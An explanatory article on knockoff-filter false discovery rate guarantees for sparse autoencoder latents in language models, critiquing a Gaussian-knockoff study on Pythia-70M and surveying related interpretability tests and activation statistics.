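# Do false-discovery guarantees in interpretability survive non-Gaussian activations?

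## How a false-discovery guarantee for features works

Interpretability research examines a neural network's internals to try to explain how it arrives at its outputs. While a language model processes a text, each layer produces a vector of numbers called activations. A single activation tends to respond to several unrelated things, so it is hard to interpret on its own. Many researchers therefore pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set.

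In the common form that Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe, an encoder turns the activation vector $h$ into coefficients $z_1, \dots, z_m$, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as $\hat h = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$, where $b$ is a constant vector and each $d_j$ is a learned direction. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\big],$$

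where $\Omega$ is a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. Each coefficient with its direction is a latent. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models in which every latent has its own learned threshold, and the encoder sets any value below it to exactly zero. These SAEs have between 16,000 and about a million latents, and training aims for 10 to 150 non-zero ones at a time. With 16,000 latents and a target of 100, the average activation rate (the share of inputs on which a latent is not zero) is about 0.6%.

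A typical study then asks which latents are related to some label, such as whether a film review is positive. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who finds hundreds of latents that seem to correlate with sentiment in an SAE with 32,000. If all 32,000 were unrelated to the label and the researcher tested each at the 5% level, about 1,600 would pass by chance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists much larger SAEs, including one with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million are live.

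Enkhbayar's remedy was the knockoff filter, a statistical method that compares each feature with a synthetic copy and attaches an error rate to the resulting list of features. The copies were drawn from a Gaussian distribution (the multivariate bell curve), but feature activations are not Gaussian because they are exactly zero on most inputs. How much this mismatch matters depends on what the error rate means and on which step of the method uses the distribution.

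### What the error rate counts

Suppose a procedure reports $R$ features and $V$ of them are false. The false discovery proportion is $V/R$, or zero for an empty list. The false discovery rate (FDR) is its expected value:

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right].$$

A procedure controls the FDR at level $q$ if the FDR is at most $q$ whatever the truth about the features. Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, explain informally that out of 100 discoveries at the 10% level, one can expect at most 10 to be false. That error rate is often tolerable for a list of candidates that someone will examine further.

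"False" needs a definition too. In the standard treatment, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, call a feature $X_j$ null if the label $Y$ is independent of it given all the other features, which they write $X_{-j}$:

$$Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}.$$

A null feature tells nothing more about the label once all other features are known. Reporting one is a false discovery.

A latent can correlate with the label and still be null. For example, one latent might fire on the word "superb" and another on exclamation marks. If exclamation marks are common in positive reviews only because they accompany words like "superb", the exclamation latent correlates with sentiment but is null. A feature can also be independent of the label on its own without being null. Candès and colleagues give the example of two fair coin flips and a label that equals 1 exactly when the flips differ. Each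 flip alone is independent of the label, but the two together determine it, so neither is null.

If two features are exact duplicates, both are null because each carries the other's information, so a perfectly accurate procedure would report neither. SAE latents can be nearly this redundant. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe "splitting", where one concept spreads over several latents, and "absorption", where a specialised latent also carries a broader property. Whether a latent is null therefore depends partly on which other latents are in the analysis.

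A feature can also be non-null without the network using it. The label usually comes from outside the network, such as a human judgement of the review, and the definition of non-null doesn't involve the network's output. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a latent may predict sentiment, support steering of sentiment, or mediate the model's own decision about sentiment, and that each of these claims needs its own test. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that observational data do not in general determine what an intervention on a latent would do. Their simplest example has two identical coordinates and an output that depends only on the second. A linear probe on the first coordinate predicts that the output will change by one unit for each unit change in that coordinate, but changing that coordinate alone has no effect.

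They found the same gap in real models. In Gemma-2-9B, they used an importance ranking of latents for a task about national languages. Zeroing the top latent barely changed the probability of the answer "Turkish", while zeroing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked that example after the fact, but the aggregate results show the same pattern. Across four models, among ablations that had any effect, linear probes correctly predicted the direction of the change in 17 to 35% of cases (counting a prediction of no change as wrong), compared with 91 to 97% for predictions from the network's gradients. An FDR guarantee about null features therefore limits errors about prediction, but it doesn't limit how many of the reported latents have no effect in the network.

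Fitting a logistic regression on all features and applying a standard multiple-testing correction to their p-values may not control false discoveries, because the p-values can be too small. Candès and colleagues simulated these p-values for 500 observations and 200 features when no feature predicted the label. A p-value fell below 5% in about 17% of runs and below 0.1% in about 1.5% of runs, the latter fifteen times too often. They also noted that it was unclear how to get such p-values at all with more features than observations.

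### Making the copies

The knockoff filter uses a synthetic copy of each feature instead of p-values. Each copy, called a knockoff, contains no information about the label beyond what the real features contain, so the copies show how important a useless feature can look by chance.

Shuffling a feature's values across inputs would also give a useless copy, but that copy would be a bad control. The exclamation latent above correlates with sentiment because it correlates with the "superb" latent. Shuffling breaks that connection, so the shuffled copy looks less important than the null feature it is supposed to stand in for. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2019) likewise explain in *Robust inference with knockoffs* that the copy of a null feature has to mimic its dependence on the real signals.

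Candès and colleagues accordingly impose two conditions on the knockoffs $\tilde X_1, \dots, \tilde X_p$. The researcher must make them without looking at the label. They must also satisfy swap symmetry, meaning that exchanging any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all $2p$ variables unchanged. With two features and a swap of the first, this reads

$$(X_1, X_2, \tilde X_1, \tilde X_2) \overset{d}{=} (\tilde X_1, X_2, X_1, \tilde X_2),$$

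where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". Someone who saw a feature and its knockoff side by side, with all the other columns but without the label, could only guess which was the original. (A knockoff identical to its feature meets both conditions and is useless, since no comparison between the two can ever favour either. A good knockoff obeys the symmetry and otherwise resembles its original as little as possible.)

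Swap symmetry concerns only the features and their knockoffs, but for null features it also holds when the label $Y$ is included, and the rest of the guarantee depends on this. Given the real features, the distribution of $Y$ does not depend on the knockoffs. If $X_j$ is null, that distribution does not depend on $X_j$ either, so replacing $X_j$ with $\tilde X_j$ does not change it. Swapping the two therefore leaves the joint distribution of features, knockoffs and label unchanged. The argument fails for a non-null feature because the original carries information about the label that its knockoff lacks.

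### From copies to signs

The researcher next fits a predictive model to the features and knockoffs together and reads off an importance score for each, $Z_j$ for the feature and $\tilde Z_j$ for its knockoff. A popular choice is the absolute size of the coefficient in a lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. The knockoff statistic is the difference,

$$W_j = Z_j - \tilde Z_j.$$

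The only requirement is that swapping feature $j$ with its knockoff flips the sign of $W_j$ and leaves the other $W$ values unchanged. The $W$ values can be computed with a regression, a random forest or another black-box model. The researcher can even tune the model on the same data, as long as the tuning treats originals and knockoffs alike.

Swapping a null feature with its knockoff turns $W_j$ into $-W_j$ by construction and, by the symmetry above, leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. So $W_j$ and $-W_j$ have the same distribution, and a value near $+2$ is exactly as likely as one near $-2$. Since the argument also holds when any set of null features is swapped at once, Candès and colleagues get the stronger result that, given the absolute values of all the $W$s, the signs of the null ones are independent fair coin flips.

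This makes it possible to estimate something nobody can observe. Suppose the researcher reports every feature with $W_j \ge t$. Some of these are null, and nothing marks them out. But null features land below $-t$ as often as they land above $t$, so

$$\#\{\text{null } j : W_j \ge t\} \;\approx\; \#\{\text{null } j : W_j \le -t\} \;\le\; \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}.$$

The count on the right is visible. It errs on the cautious side, because an unlucky real signal can land there too. Dividing it by the number of reported features gives an estimate of the false discovery proportion. Write $R(t)$ for the number of features with $W_j \ge t$ and $M(t)$ for the number with $W_j \le -t$, so that the estimate is $M(t)/R(t)$. The rule that Barber and Candès call knockoff+ picks the smallest threshold at which a slightly inflated version of this estimate is acceptable:

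$$\tau = \min\Big\{ t : \frac{1 + M(t)}{R(t)} \le q \Big\},$$

where $t$ runs over the observed non-zero values of $|W_j|$. If no threshold qualifies, the list is empty.

The added 1 looks like a fudge, but the proof needs it. Fix a threshold, and say that $N$ null features lie beyond it on one side or the other, $V$ of them on the positive side. Because there are at least $N - V$ negatives in all, a list that meets the rule obeys

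$$\frac{V}{R} \;\le\; q \cdot \frac{V}{1 + N - V}.$$

When the signs are fair coin flips, the fraction on the right has expected value $1 - 2^{-N}$, which is less than 1, so the expected proportion of false discoveries is at most $q$. Without the 1 added to it, the denominator would be zero whenever all $N$ flips came up positive, which happens often when $N$ is small. *Response-guided knockoffs for prespecified directional FDR control in linear models* (2026) states that adding the 1 is sufficient for the guarantee and, in general, necessary.

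A gap remains because the real threshold depends on the data. Barber and Candès closed it with an optional-stopping argument, and *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (Luo, Fithian and Lei, 2022) gives a compact version. As the threshold rises from the smallest $|W_j|$, the fraction $V/(1+N-V)$ is a supermartingale, a random process that on average never increases. The knockoff+ stopping rule does not use the signs of null features that the threshold has not yet passed, so the fraction's expected value at the stopping point is no higher than its expected starting value, which is at most 1.

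### Twenty invented values

Here are twenty made-up $W$ values, from largest to smallest in absolute value: 4.1, 3.6, 3.3, 2.9, 2.7, 2.4, 2.2, 1.9, 1.7, 1.5, 1.3, −1.1, 0.9, −0.8, 0.7, −0.6, 0.5, −0.4, −0.3, 0.2. The counts at several thresholds follow.

| Threshold $t$ | Values at or above $t$ | Values at or below $-t$ | Estimate with the added 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 9 | 0 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 0 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
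| 1.3 | 11 | 0 | 1/11 = 0.09 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1 | 2/11 = 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 1 | 2/12 = 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 13 | 3 | 4/13 = 0.31 |

At $q = 0.1$, the smallest threshold that qualifies is 1.3, and the researcher reports eleven features. At $q = 0.2$, the smallest is 0.9, and the researcher reports twelve.

In the first row, nine features beat their knockoffs by a wide margin and there are no large negative values, but nine features are too few for the method to select any. The numerator is never below 1, so an estimate of 0.1 requires at least ten positive values. At $q = 0.1$, the method therefore selects either at least ten features or none. Luo and colleagues call this the threshold phenomenon and note that it holds even when the evidence for a few individual features is overwhelming. *Asymptotically Optimal Knockoff Statistics via the Masked Likelihood Ratio* (2022) restates the rule as a requirement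 that at least $(k+1)/(1+q)$, rounded up, of the $k$ largest values in absolute size be positive. At $q = 0.1$, this requires ten positive values both when $k = 9$, which is impossible, and when $k = 10$, where every value must be positive.

Each negative value beyond the threshold raises the minimum by another ten. If the value 2.2 in the example were −2.2, the lowest estimate at any threshold would be 1/6, or 0.17, and the researcher would report nothing. The sign of one $W$ can therefore determine the outcome, and this matters if the way the knockoffs are constructed might bias the signs.

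### An average over studies

The theorem bounds the expected proportion of false discoveries. If the whole study were repeated many times with fresh inputs, labels and knockoffs, the average proportion across the resulting lists would be at most $q$. A procedure that produced no false discoveries in nine studies out of ten and only false discoveries in the tenth would satisfy this bound at $q = 0.1$.

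The guarantee limits the average proportion of false discoveries, but not the proportion in any one list. It therefore does not support the sentence Enkhbayar suggests researchers can report, that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". Candès and colleagues write that people care about the proportion in the list at hand, and that false discovery rate (FDR) control is useful only if that proportion stays fairly close to its average. Their warning concerns the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard correction for p-values, which under correlation can produce empty lists most of the time and occasionally a very bad one.

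The theorem also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one population. This is reasonable when each review contributes one row of activations, but not when the rows come from neighbouring words in the same review.

### Gaussian knockoffs, and where the distribution enters

Swap symmetry is a demanding condition, but for Gaussian features there is a formula that meets it. Let the features have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Choose a diagonal matrix $D$ with non-negative entries, small enough that $2\Sigma - D$ is still positive semidefinite (so that the covariances below are possible ones). Then for each observation draw

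$$\tilde X \mid X \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\big(X - D\Sigma^{-1}(X - \mu),\;\; 2D - D\Sigma^{-1}D\big).$$

Each knockoff vector is a linear adjustment of the original observation plus fresh Gaussian noise. Features and knockoffs together have the covariance matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} \Sigma & \Sigma - D \\ \Sigma - D & \Sigma \end{pmatrix}.$$

The knockoffs have the same covariances with one another as the original features do, and the knockoff of feature $j$ has the same covariance with any other feature $k$ as feature $j$ does. Only the covariance between a feature and its own knockoff can change, and $D$ reduces it. Larger entries in $D$ make each knockoff less like its original, which makes real signals easier to detect.

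Correlations between features limit how large those entries can be. When every feature has variance 1, the simplest choice is to set them all to twice the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, or to 1 if that is smaller. Two features with correlation 0.9 have a smallest eigenvalue of 0.1, so the entries are 0.2 and each knockoff has correlation 0.8 with its original. Candès and colleagues warn that with many features the smallest eigenvalue tends to be extremely small, which makes these knockoffs nearly indistinguishable from the originals. The procedure then makes fewer discoveries, but the FDR bound still holds.

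The formula matches the means and covariances of features with any distribution, because the algebra behind the matrix uses only these first two moments. Means and covariances fully determine a Gaussian distribution, so matching them gives full swap symmetry for Gaussian features. For other features, the formula gives what Candès and colleagues call second-order knockoffs. A swap preserves their means and covariances but can alter the tails, the share of exact zeros, and any dependence that covariance does not capture.

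The method uses the distribution of the features only to draw the knockoffs. The importance score can be any statistic that changes sign when a feature is swapped with its knockoff, and the threshold is calculated from the $W$ values. The method assumes nothing about how the label depends on the features, so the relationship can be linear, complicated or absent, but it does need the joint distribution of all the features. Candès and colleagues call this choice "model X, not Y" and recommend it when unlabelled data is plentiful. Interpretability seems to be such a setting, since anyone with access to a network can compute as many unlabelled activations as their compute budget allows.

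More data improves estimates of the mean and covariance, but it does not make a Gaussian formula correct for non-Gaussian activations. Exact knockoffs exist in principle for any known distribution. Candès and colleagues give an algorithm that draws each knockoff in turn from the distribution of its feature given all the other features and the knockoffs drawn so far. However, those conditional distributions are hard to determine for hundreds or thousands of latents.

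When the surrogate distribution used to generate the knockoffs is wrong, swapping a feature with its knockoff can change the joint distribution, and the signs of null features may no longer be fair coin flips. Barber and colleagues bound how far the false discovery rate can rise as a result. For example, if each null sign were positive 60% of the time, there would be on average 1.5 null features above $t$ for every one below $-t$, and a list with an estimated 10% of false discoveries could contain about 15%. If null signs were more often negative, the list would contain fewer false discoveries than estimated but miss some real features. The $W$ values alone do not reveal either bias, because nobody knows which of them belong to null features.

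## Gaussian knockoffs applied to sparse autoencoder latents

Enkhbayar's study, published in November 2025, used Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters. Its inputs were 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. Enkhbayar passed the model's layer 3 activations through a public SAE with 32,768 latents and kept the 512 latents with the highest mean activation. Enkhbayar then drew a Gaussian knockoff for each of the 512, fit a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to the originals and knockoffs together, and computed the $W$ values. At $q = 0.1$ the threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed it. Enkhbayar describes the result as 129 real features with a provable FDR of at most 0.1.

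Enkhbayar points out that multiple-testing correction is standard in genomics and neuroscience but has had less attention in interpretability. *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* (2025) tackled the same problem for social scientists at about the same time, with a framework that turns texts into a sparse dictionary of interpretable concepts and then accounts for the number of hypotheses tested. Enkhbayar's new step was to apply knockoffs to SAE latents, but Gaussian knockoffs had been used before. According to *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (2025), DeepPINK, an earlier method for selecting features with neural networks, originally used Gaussian knockoffs based on an estimated precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix).

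### Cutting 32,768 latents to 512

Enkhbayar explains the cut by saying that a stable covariance estimate needs more observations than features. With fewer sentences than latents, the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated covariance matrix is also exactly zero. If the entries of $D$ are set to twice that eigenvalue, they are all zero, and every Gaussian knockoff is identical to its original. So 4,096 sentences are enough to build knockoffs for 512 latents but not for 32,768.

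The cut used only activations, so it doesn't break the requirement that the copies be made without using the labels. It changes which latents are null, however, because the test no longer conditions on the 32,256 discarded latents. Suppose the "superb" latent from the earlier example was discarded and the exclamation-mark latent was kept. The exclamation-mark latent may now be the best remaining evidence of the word "superb", which would make it a correct discovery among the 512 even though it is null in the full SAE.

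Mean activation is the activation rate multiplied by the average value when the latent is active, so the ranking favours latents that fire often. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports problems with a similar ranking, by firing frequency, in SAEs for two larger Pythia models. That ranking selected always-on latents, and every one of the supposedly most interpretable had "the" as its top token. Choosing the twelve "most selective" latents also failed, because their top tokens occurred only 3 to 29 times in held-out text, too few for an intervention test. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the cut may miss rare but important latents, but it did not leave only always-on ones, since the 129 include latents active on 5.2% and 6.5% of inputs.

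An SAE produces one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), while this regression needs one row per sentence. How a researcher combines the tokens affects how many zeros remain. If a latent fires independently on each token with probability 0.6%, it fires at least once in about 11% of 20-token sentences. Averaging over tokens or taking the maximum therefore gives a column that is about 89% zeros, whereas using only the last token gives one that is 99.4% zeros. Pooling helps somewhat, but the column is still far from Gaussian.

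### How close the copies are to the originals

Enkhbayar set every diagonal entry of $D$ to the same number,

$$s = \min(2\lambda_{\min},\ 0.95),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. For latents with variance 1, each knockoff then has correlation $1 - s$ with its original.

A single redundant pair can make this number tiny for everyone. Suppose that two of the 512 latents have correlation 0.99 and that all the others are uncorrelated. The smallest eigenvalue is 0.01, so $s = 0.02$, and all 512 knockoffs have correlation 0.98 with their originals. Yet 510 of the latents could have had completely uncorrelated copies. Feature splitting makes such pairs quite plausible in an SAE. Candès and colleagues describe an alternative that chooses a separate entry for each feature by solving

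$$\min_{s_1,\dots,s_p} \sum_j |1 - s_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_j \ge 0,\ \ \mathrm{diag}(s) \preceq 2\Sigma,$$

where the last condition means that $2\Sigma - \mathrm{diag}(s)$ has no negative eigenvalue. In the example, this would give the redundant pair entries of 0.02 and the other 510 entries of 1. The cost of solving it becomes prohibitive for very large numbers of features, but 512 is probably manageable, and Candès and colleagues also give a cheaper version that works on blocks of features.

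Estimation error shrinks $s$ further. If all 512 latents were independent with variance 1, the true smallest eigenvalue would be 1. By random-matrix theory, the eigenvalue estimated from 4,096 rows of well-behaved data would be near $(1 - \sqrt{512/4096})^2 \approx 0.42$, which gives $s \approx 0.84$ rather than the cap of 0.95. This reduction is modest compared with the one from redundancy.

Scaling also matters because Candès and colleagues state the rule for features rescaled to variance 1. The smallest eigenvalue can't exceed the smallest variance of any latent, so without rescaling, a single latent with variance 0.01 limits $s$ to at most 0.02. A latent with variance 1 then has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its copy, even if the latents are independent.

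A small $s$ reduces the number of discoveries, so a list of 129 suggests that $s$ was not tiny, that the sentiment signal was very strong, or that something other than the label gave the originals an advantage over their copies. Only the last would be a problem for the guarantee, and a wrong surrogate distribution is one possible cause.

### Whether the method assumes normality

The abstract says that the guarantee rests on the standard assumptions "via a Gaussian surrogate for the latent distribution", but the list of contributions says that the method does not assume normality. The knockoff filter in general does not require normality, but Gaussian knockoffs are exact only for jointly Gaussian latents.

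The latents in this study are not Gaussian. According to Neuronpedia's *1-res-sm*, an entry in a public catalogue of SAEs, the layer-1 SAE from the same release uses ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero. A latent active on 5.2% of inputs is zero on the other 94.8%. Its Gaussian copy has random noise in every row, so it is almost never zero. The original is easy to tell from the copy, so swap symmetry fails. This does not establish whether the regression responds to the difference, or whether it then favours the original or the copy.

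Enkhbayar also writes that knockoffs are guaranteed to have no true association with the label. Knockoffs add no information about the label once the real latents are known, but that doesn't guarantee that a null latent and its knockoff are equally likely to look important.

Enkhbayar estimated the covariance matrix from the same 4,096 sentences used in the regression. A 512-by-512 covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, so there are about 16 data values per entry. The estimate doesn't use the labels, so it can't leak them into the knockoff copies. But reusing the data matters for whether the robustness theorems apply to the study, and a separate set of unlabelled film reviews would have been easy to find. By contrast, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* splits 1,200 text sequences into 60% for training the SAE, 20% for scoring its features and 20% for checking their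 consequences.

### What a list of 129 allows

The published numbers do permit a rough check of how much a tilt in the signs would matter. With 129 latents at or above 0.158, the knockoff+ rule requires

$$\frac{1 + M}{129} \le 0.1,$$

where $M$ is the number of latents at or below −0.158. So $M$ is at most 11. If null latents are equally likely to land on either side, one should expect at most about 11 nulls among the 129 as well, or 8.5% of the list.

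Now suppose the comparison is biased toward the originals, so that a null latent beyond the threshold is positive with probability $\theta$ instead of one half. There are then on average $\theta/(1-\theta)$ positive nulls for each negative null. If all 11 permitted negatives are null, this gives the following.

| Chance that a null sign is positive | Expected nulls among the 129 | Share of the list |
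|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.7 | 3% |
| 40% | 7.3 | 6% |
| 50% | 11 | 9% |
| 60% | 16.5 | 13% |
| 75% | 33 | 26% |
| 90% | 99 | 77% |

If nulls have a 75% chance of being positive, they are three times as likely to be positive as negative, and about 33 of the 129 could be false. The observed counts would be the same, so the procedure would still report an estimate below 10%. These figures are rough because real latents can also have negative values, and the probability is unlikely to be the same for every null.

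By the same arithmetic, all 129 latents could be false, with 11 on the negative side, only if null signs were positive about 92% of the time. A tilt that large would be a drastic failure, so the list very likely contains some latents that help predict sentiment. But a much smaller tilt toward positive signs would be enough to break the 10% claim, and the study did not measure the tilt. Researchers could measure it by pairing the real activations with labels generated by a known rule, so that they know which latents are null.

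The specific list also calls for caution because the knockoffs are generated randomly. Enkhbayar's code is public and uses fixed random seeds, so anyone who runs it should get the same 129 latents. Another seed would produce different knockoffs and might change the list, particularly where two latents are nearly interchangeable. This weakens Enkhbayar's expectation that selected latents should replicate on new data from the same distribution. An FDR bound doesn't ensure that a second study would have the power to find the same non-null latents.

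### Signal, noise and negative values

Enkhbayar reports that knockoff statistics were 5.40 times as large among selected latents as among the others, and calls this a signal-to-noise ratio. Enkhbayar also reports a large Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. Neither number is evidence of error control, because $W$ determined which latents were in each group. If the largest 129 of 512 random draws from a standard normal distribution are put in one group and the rest in another, Cohen's $d$ will be about 2.5 even though there is no signal, and 0.8 conventionally counts as large.

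*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* avoids this mistake with its own latents. It selects the 150 highest-scoring latents for each SAE and does not count it as a result that they all pass the score's threshold, because the selection guarantees that. In one run, it instead used a separate consequence test, on which 600 selected latents scored 0.46 and controls that fired equally often scored 0.07. This comparison is informative because the selection did not guarantee its outcome.

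According to the abstract, about 25% of the latents carry task-relevant signal and 75% do not. These percentages are the shares of the 512 latents that the procedure selected (129) and did not select (383). The procedure limits false inclusions but does not bound how many real features it leaves out. A latent can miss the threshold because it is null, because its effect is weak, or because its copy resembles it too closely for the regression to tell them apart. Being left off the list is therefore not evidence that a latent is null.

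The 75% figure doesn't imply that naive analyses of latents will be "dominated by false positives", as Enkhbayar infers, even if all 383 are null. With valid p-values, an uncorrected 5% test would flag about 19 of them on average, far fewer than 129. Naive analyses can still go badly wrong, mostly because they test plain correlation and many null latents are correlated with the label.

The study also misreads negative $W$ values as signs of misleading latents. Null latents should produce negative values half the time, leaving aside exact ties, which are common with the lasso. A set of mostly null latents with no negative values would be a reason to suspect the knockoff copies.

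The study's language about "real" features and "genuine computational patterns" goes beyond what a test of prediction can show. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions in which either the encoder or the decoder is frozen at random values. When a classifier used the best five latents, the frozen versions did only 3 to 8% worse. Latents can therefore predict labels nearly as well when half of the SAE is untrained, so passing even a valid knockoff filter wouldn't show that a latent reflects how the network works.

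### Related tests in 2026

The closest study to a replication used a different model and task. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera ran knockoffs with a Gaussian fit on 89 candidate latents from GPT-2 small. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The knockoffs selected none of the latents. Khera's own method, which zeroes latents and measures the effect, selected six at a 5% error level, and five of those had published interpretations that fit the task.

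The minimum list size could explain this result just as well as a failure of Gaussian knockoffs on SAEs could. At $q = 0.05$, knockoff+ must select at least 20 latents or none. If only six were non-null and all six ranked first, a list of 20 would require the next 14 latents, all nulls, to have positive signs. Each null is equally likely to have a positive or negative sign, so the probability of this is 1 in 16,384, and even perfect knockoffs would almost certainly have returned an empty list. The two methods also test different things, since Khera tests whether the network needs a latent and knockoffs test whether the latent adds to a prediction. The result doesn't contradict Enkhbayar's 129 and provides little evidence about the Gaussian assumption.

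*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses a simpler method on the same model and task. It runs a t-test on each of 24,576 latents to check whether its mean differs between prompts where the model succeeds and prompts where it fails. It then applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false discovery. The stated reason for this strict standard is that someone will read and interpret every latent on the list. The method doesn't require synthetic copies, a covariance matrix, or discarding most of the SAE first.

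Its drawback is that it tests each latent separately, so a latent that is merely correlated with an important one can pass. Candès and colleagues accept that such findings can be useful in genetics, where a correlated variant points to an important one nearby. But they object that the unit of discovery is then a region of the genome, while the error rate still counts individual variants. A similar objection would apply to a family of latents that split one concept between them. Candès and colleagues add that separate tests often have less power than a joint model when many features matter, because the joint model explains more of the variation in the label and leaves less noise.

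Guo and colleagues cite Enkhbayar's study as an example of work that controls selection errors but doesn't test the effects of interventions. Enkhbayar had conceded that association with a task doesn't imply causal importance, and proposed combining knockoffs with interventions. Guo and colleagues' experiments suggest that adding interventions would change which latents are selected. On prompts not used for selection, zeroing latents chosen by their gradient-based estimates had larger effects on average than zeroing latents chosen by correlations, rank tests or regression coefficients. Guo and colleagues' own observational pipeline also relied on a Gaussian approximation. It used a Gaussian transport map to handle correlated latents, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the resulting importance tests.

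## What measured activations look like

Published statistics on activations describe three kinds of number, and a finding about one may not hold for the others. A residual-stream coordinate is one entry of the vector that a language model carries from layer to layer, with each layer adding its own output. Each token has a few hundred to several thousand of these coordinates, and almost all are non-zero. An SAE latent on a single token is usually zero. A pooled latent is one number for a whole text, such as the latent's average or largest value over the tokens. An analysis with one row per sentence, such as Enkhbayar's, has to use pooled latents or pick a single token from each sentence.

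### Three ways to depart from a Gaussian

A distribution has heavy tails, in the loose sense used here, if extreme values are more common than under a Gaussian. A Gaussian variable lands more than 4 standard deviations from its mean about once in 16,000 draws. A Laplace variable, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides, does so about once in 290. At 8 standard deviations, the rates are about one in 800 trillion for the Gaussian and one in 80,000 for the Laplace.

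Excess kurtosis is a common measure of this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(X-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3.$$

It is 0 for a Gaussian and 3 for a Laplace distribution. The fourth power gives a few extreme values a very large weight.

A column has a point mass at zero if it is exactly zero on a noticeable share of rows. For example, a latent that equals 2 on 5% of rows and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.44. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation is negative on 41% of rows and reaches 2 on about one row in 150,000, compared with one in 20 for the latent.

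A multimodal distribution has two or more clusters of values. Suppose half the values lie around −1 and half around +1, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.3. About 6% of the values then fall within half of the whole distribution's standard deviation from its mean, compared with 38% for a Gaussian.

Kurtosis alone can miss the last two departures. For a latent with only one possible non-zero value, the excess kurtosis is about 162 at an activation rate of 0.6%, 15 at 5%, 0 at 21% and −2 at 50%. So a latent that is always either 0 or 2 has about the same kurtosis as a Gaussian if it activates 21% of the time.

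### Massive activations in the residual stream

The best-known departure from a Gaussian distribution in the residual stream is the massive activation, a very large value in one coordinate on a few tokens. The usual criterion requires a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied this criterion to 24 model checkpoints from eight families, using 5,000 texts with about 19.5 million tokens and taking the median over the coordinates of the same token. Twenty of the checkpoints had at least one massive activation.

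Here are the largest values they list for eight of the models, each from one representative layer.

| Model | Largest magnitude |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,656 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 157,696 |
| Gemma-3-27B, instruction-tuned | 696,320 |

Size alone doesn't explain the spread. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its weights on each token, has a peak 23 times lower than the similarly sized Qwen3-32B. The pass-or-fail criterion is only a rough guide to the tail. Qwen2.5-1.5B fails it despite a peak of 7,968, because the median on that token is 13.9 and the ratio of peak to median is only about 574.

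The maximum also depends on which tokens the researcher includes. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which collected activations only at the words under study, likewise reports values near 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) reports values of about 300 in Llama-3.1-8B, on the first token. Llama's tokenizer puts a special marker at the start of each text, so no ordinary word is ever in first position, while Qwen's adds no such marker. This is probably why the first paper found very large values in Qwen but not in Llama. If so, the 30 to 40 figure suits an analysis of ordinary words but is too low for one that includes every token.

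According to Raman and colleagues, massive activations arise in the first few layers and persist through the middle of the network. A late layer then suppresses them by writing a value of similar size and opposite sign into the same coordinate. Chen and colleagues describe an early jump followed by a plateau in Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss, and gradual growth with depth in Gemma and Qwen3.5.

Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) found in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* that the largest activations in the Pythia models are in the middle layers. The largest activation was 83 times the median in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 times in the 1.4-billion model and 3,200 times in the 12-billion model. They argue that the usual criterion doesn't suit small models, in which a few coordinates stand out in the same way but stay below both thresholds. Enkhbayar's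 SAE was trained on layer 3 of the six-layer Pythia-70M, so the activations behind those 512 latents may well have had outliers that the criterion would miss.

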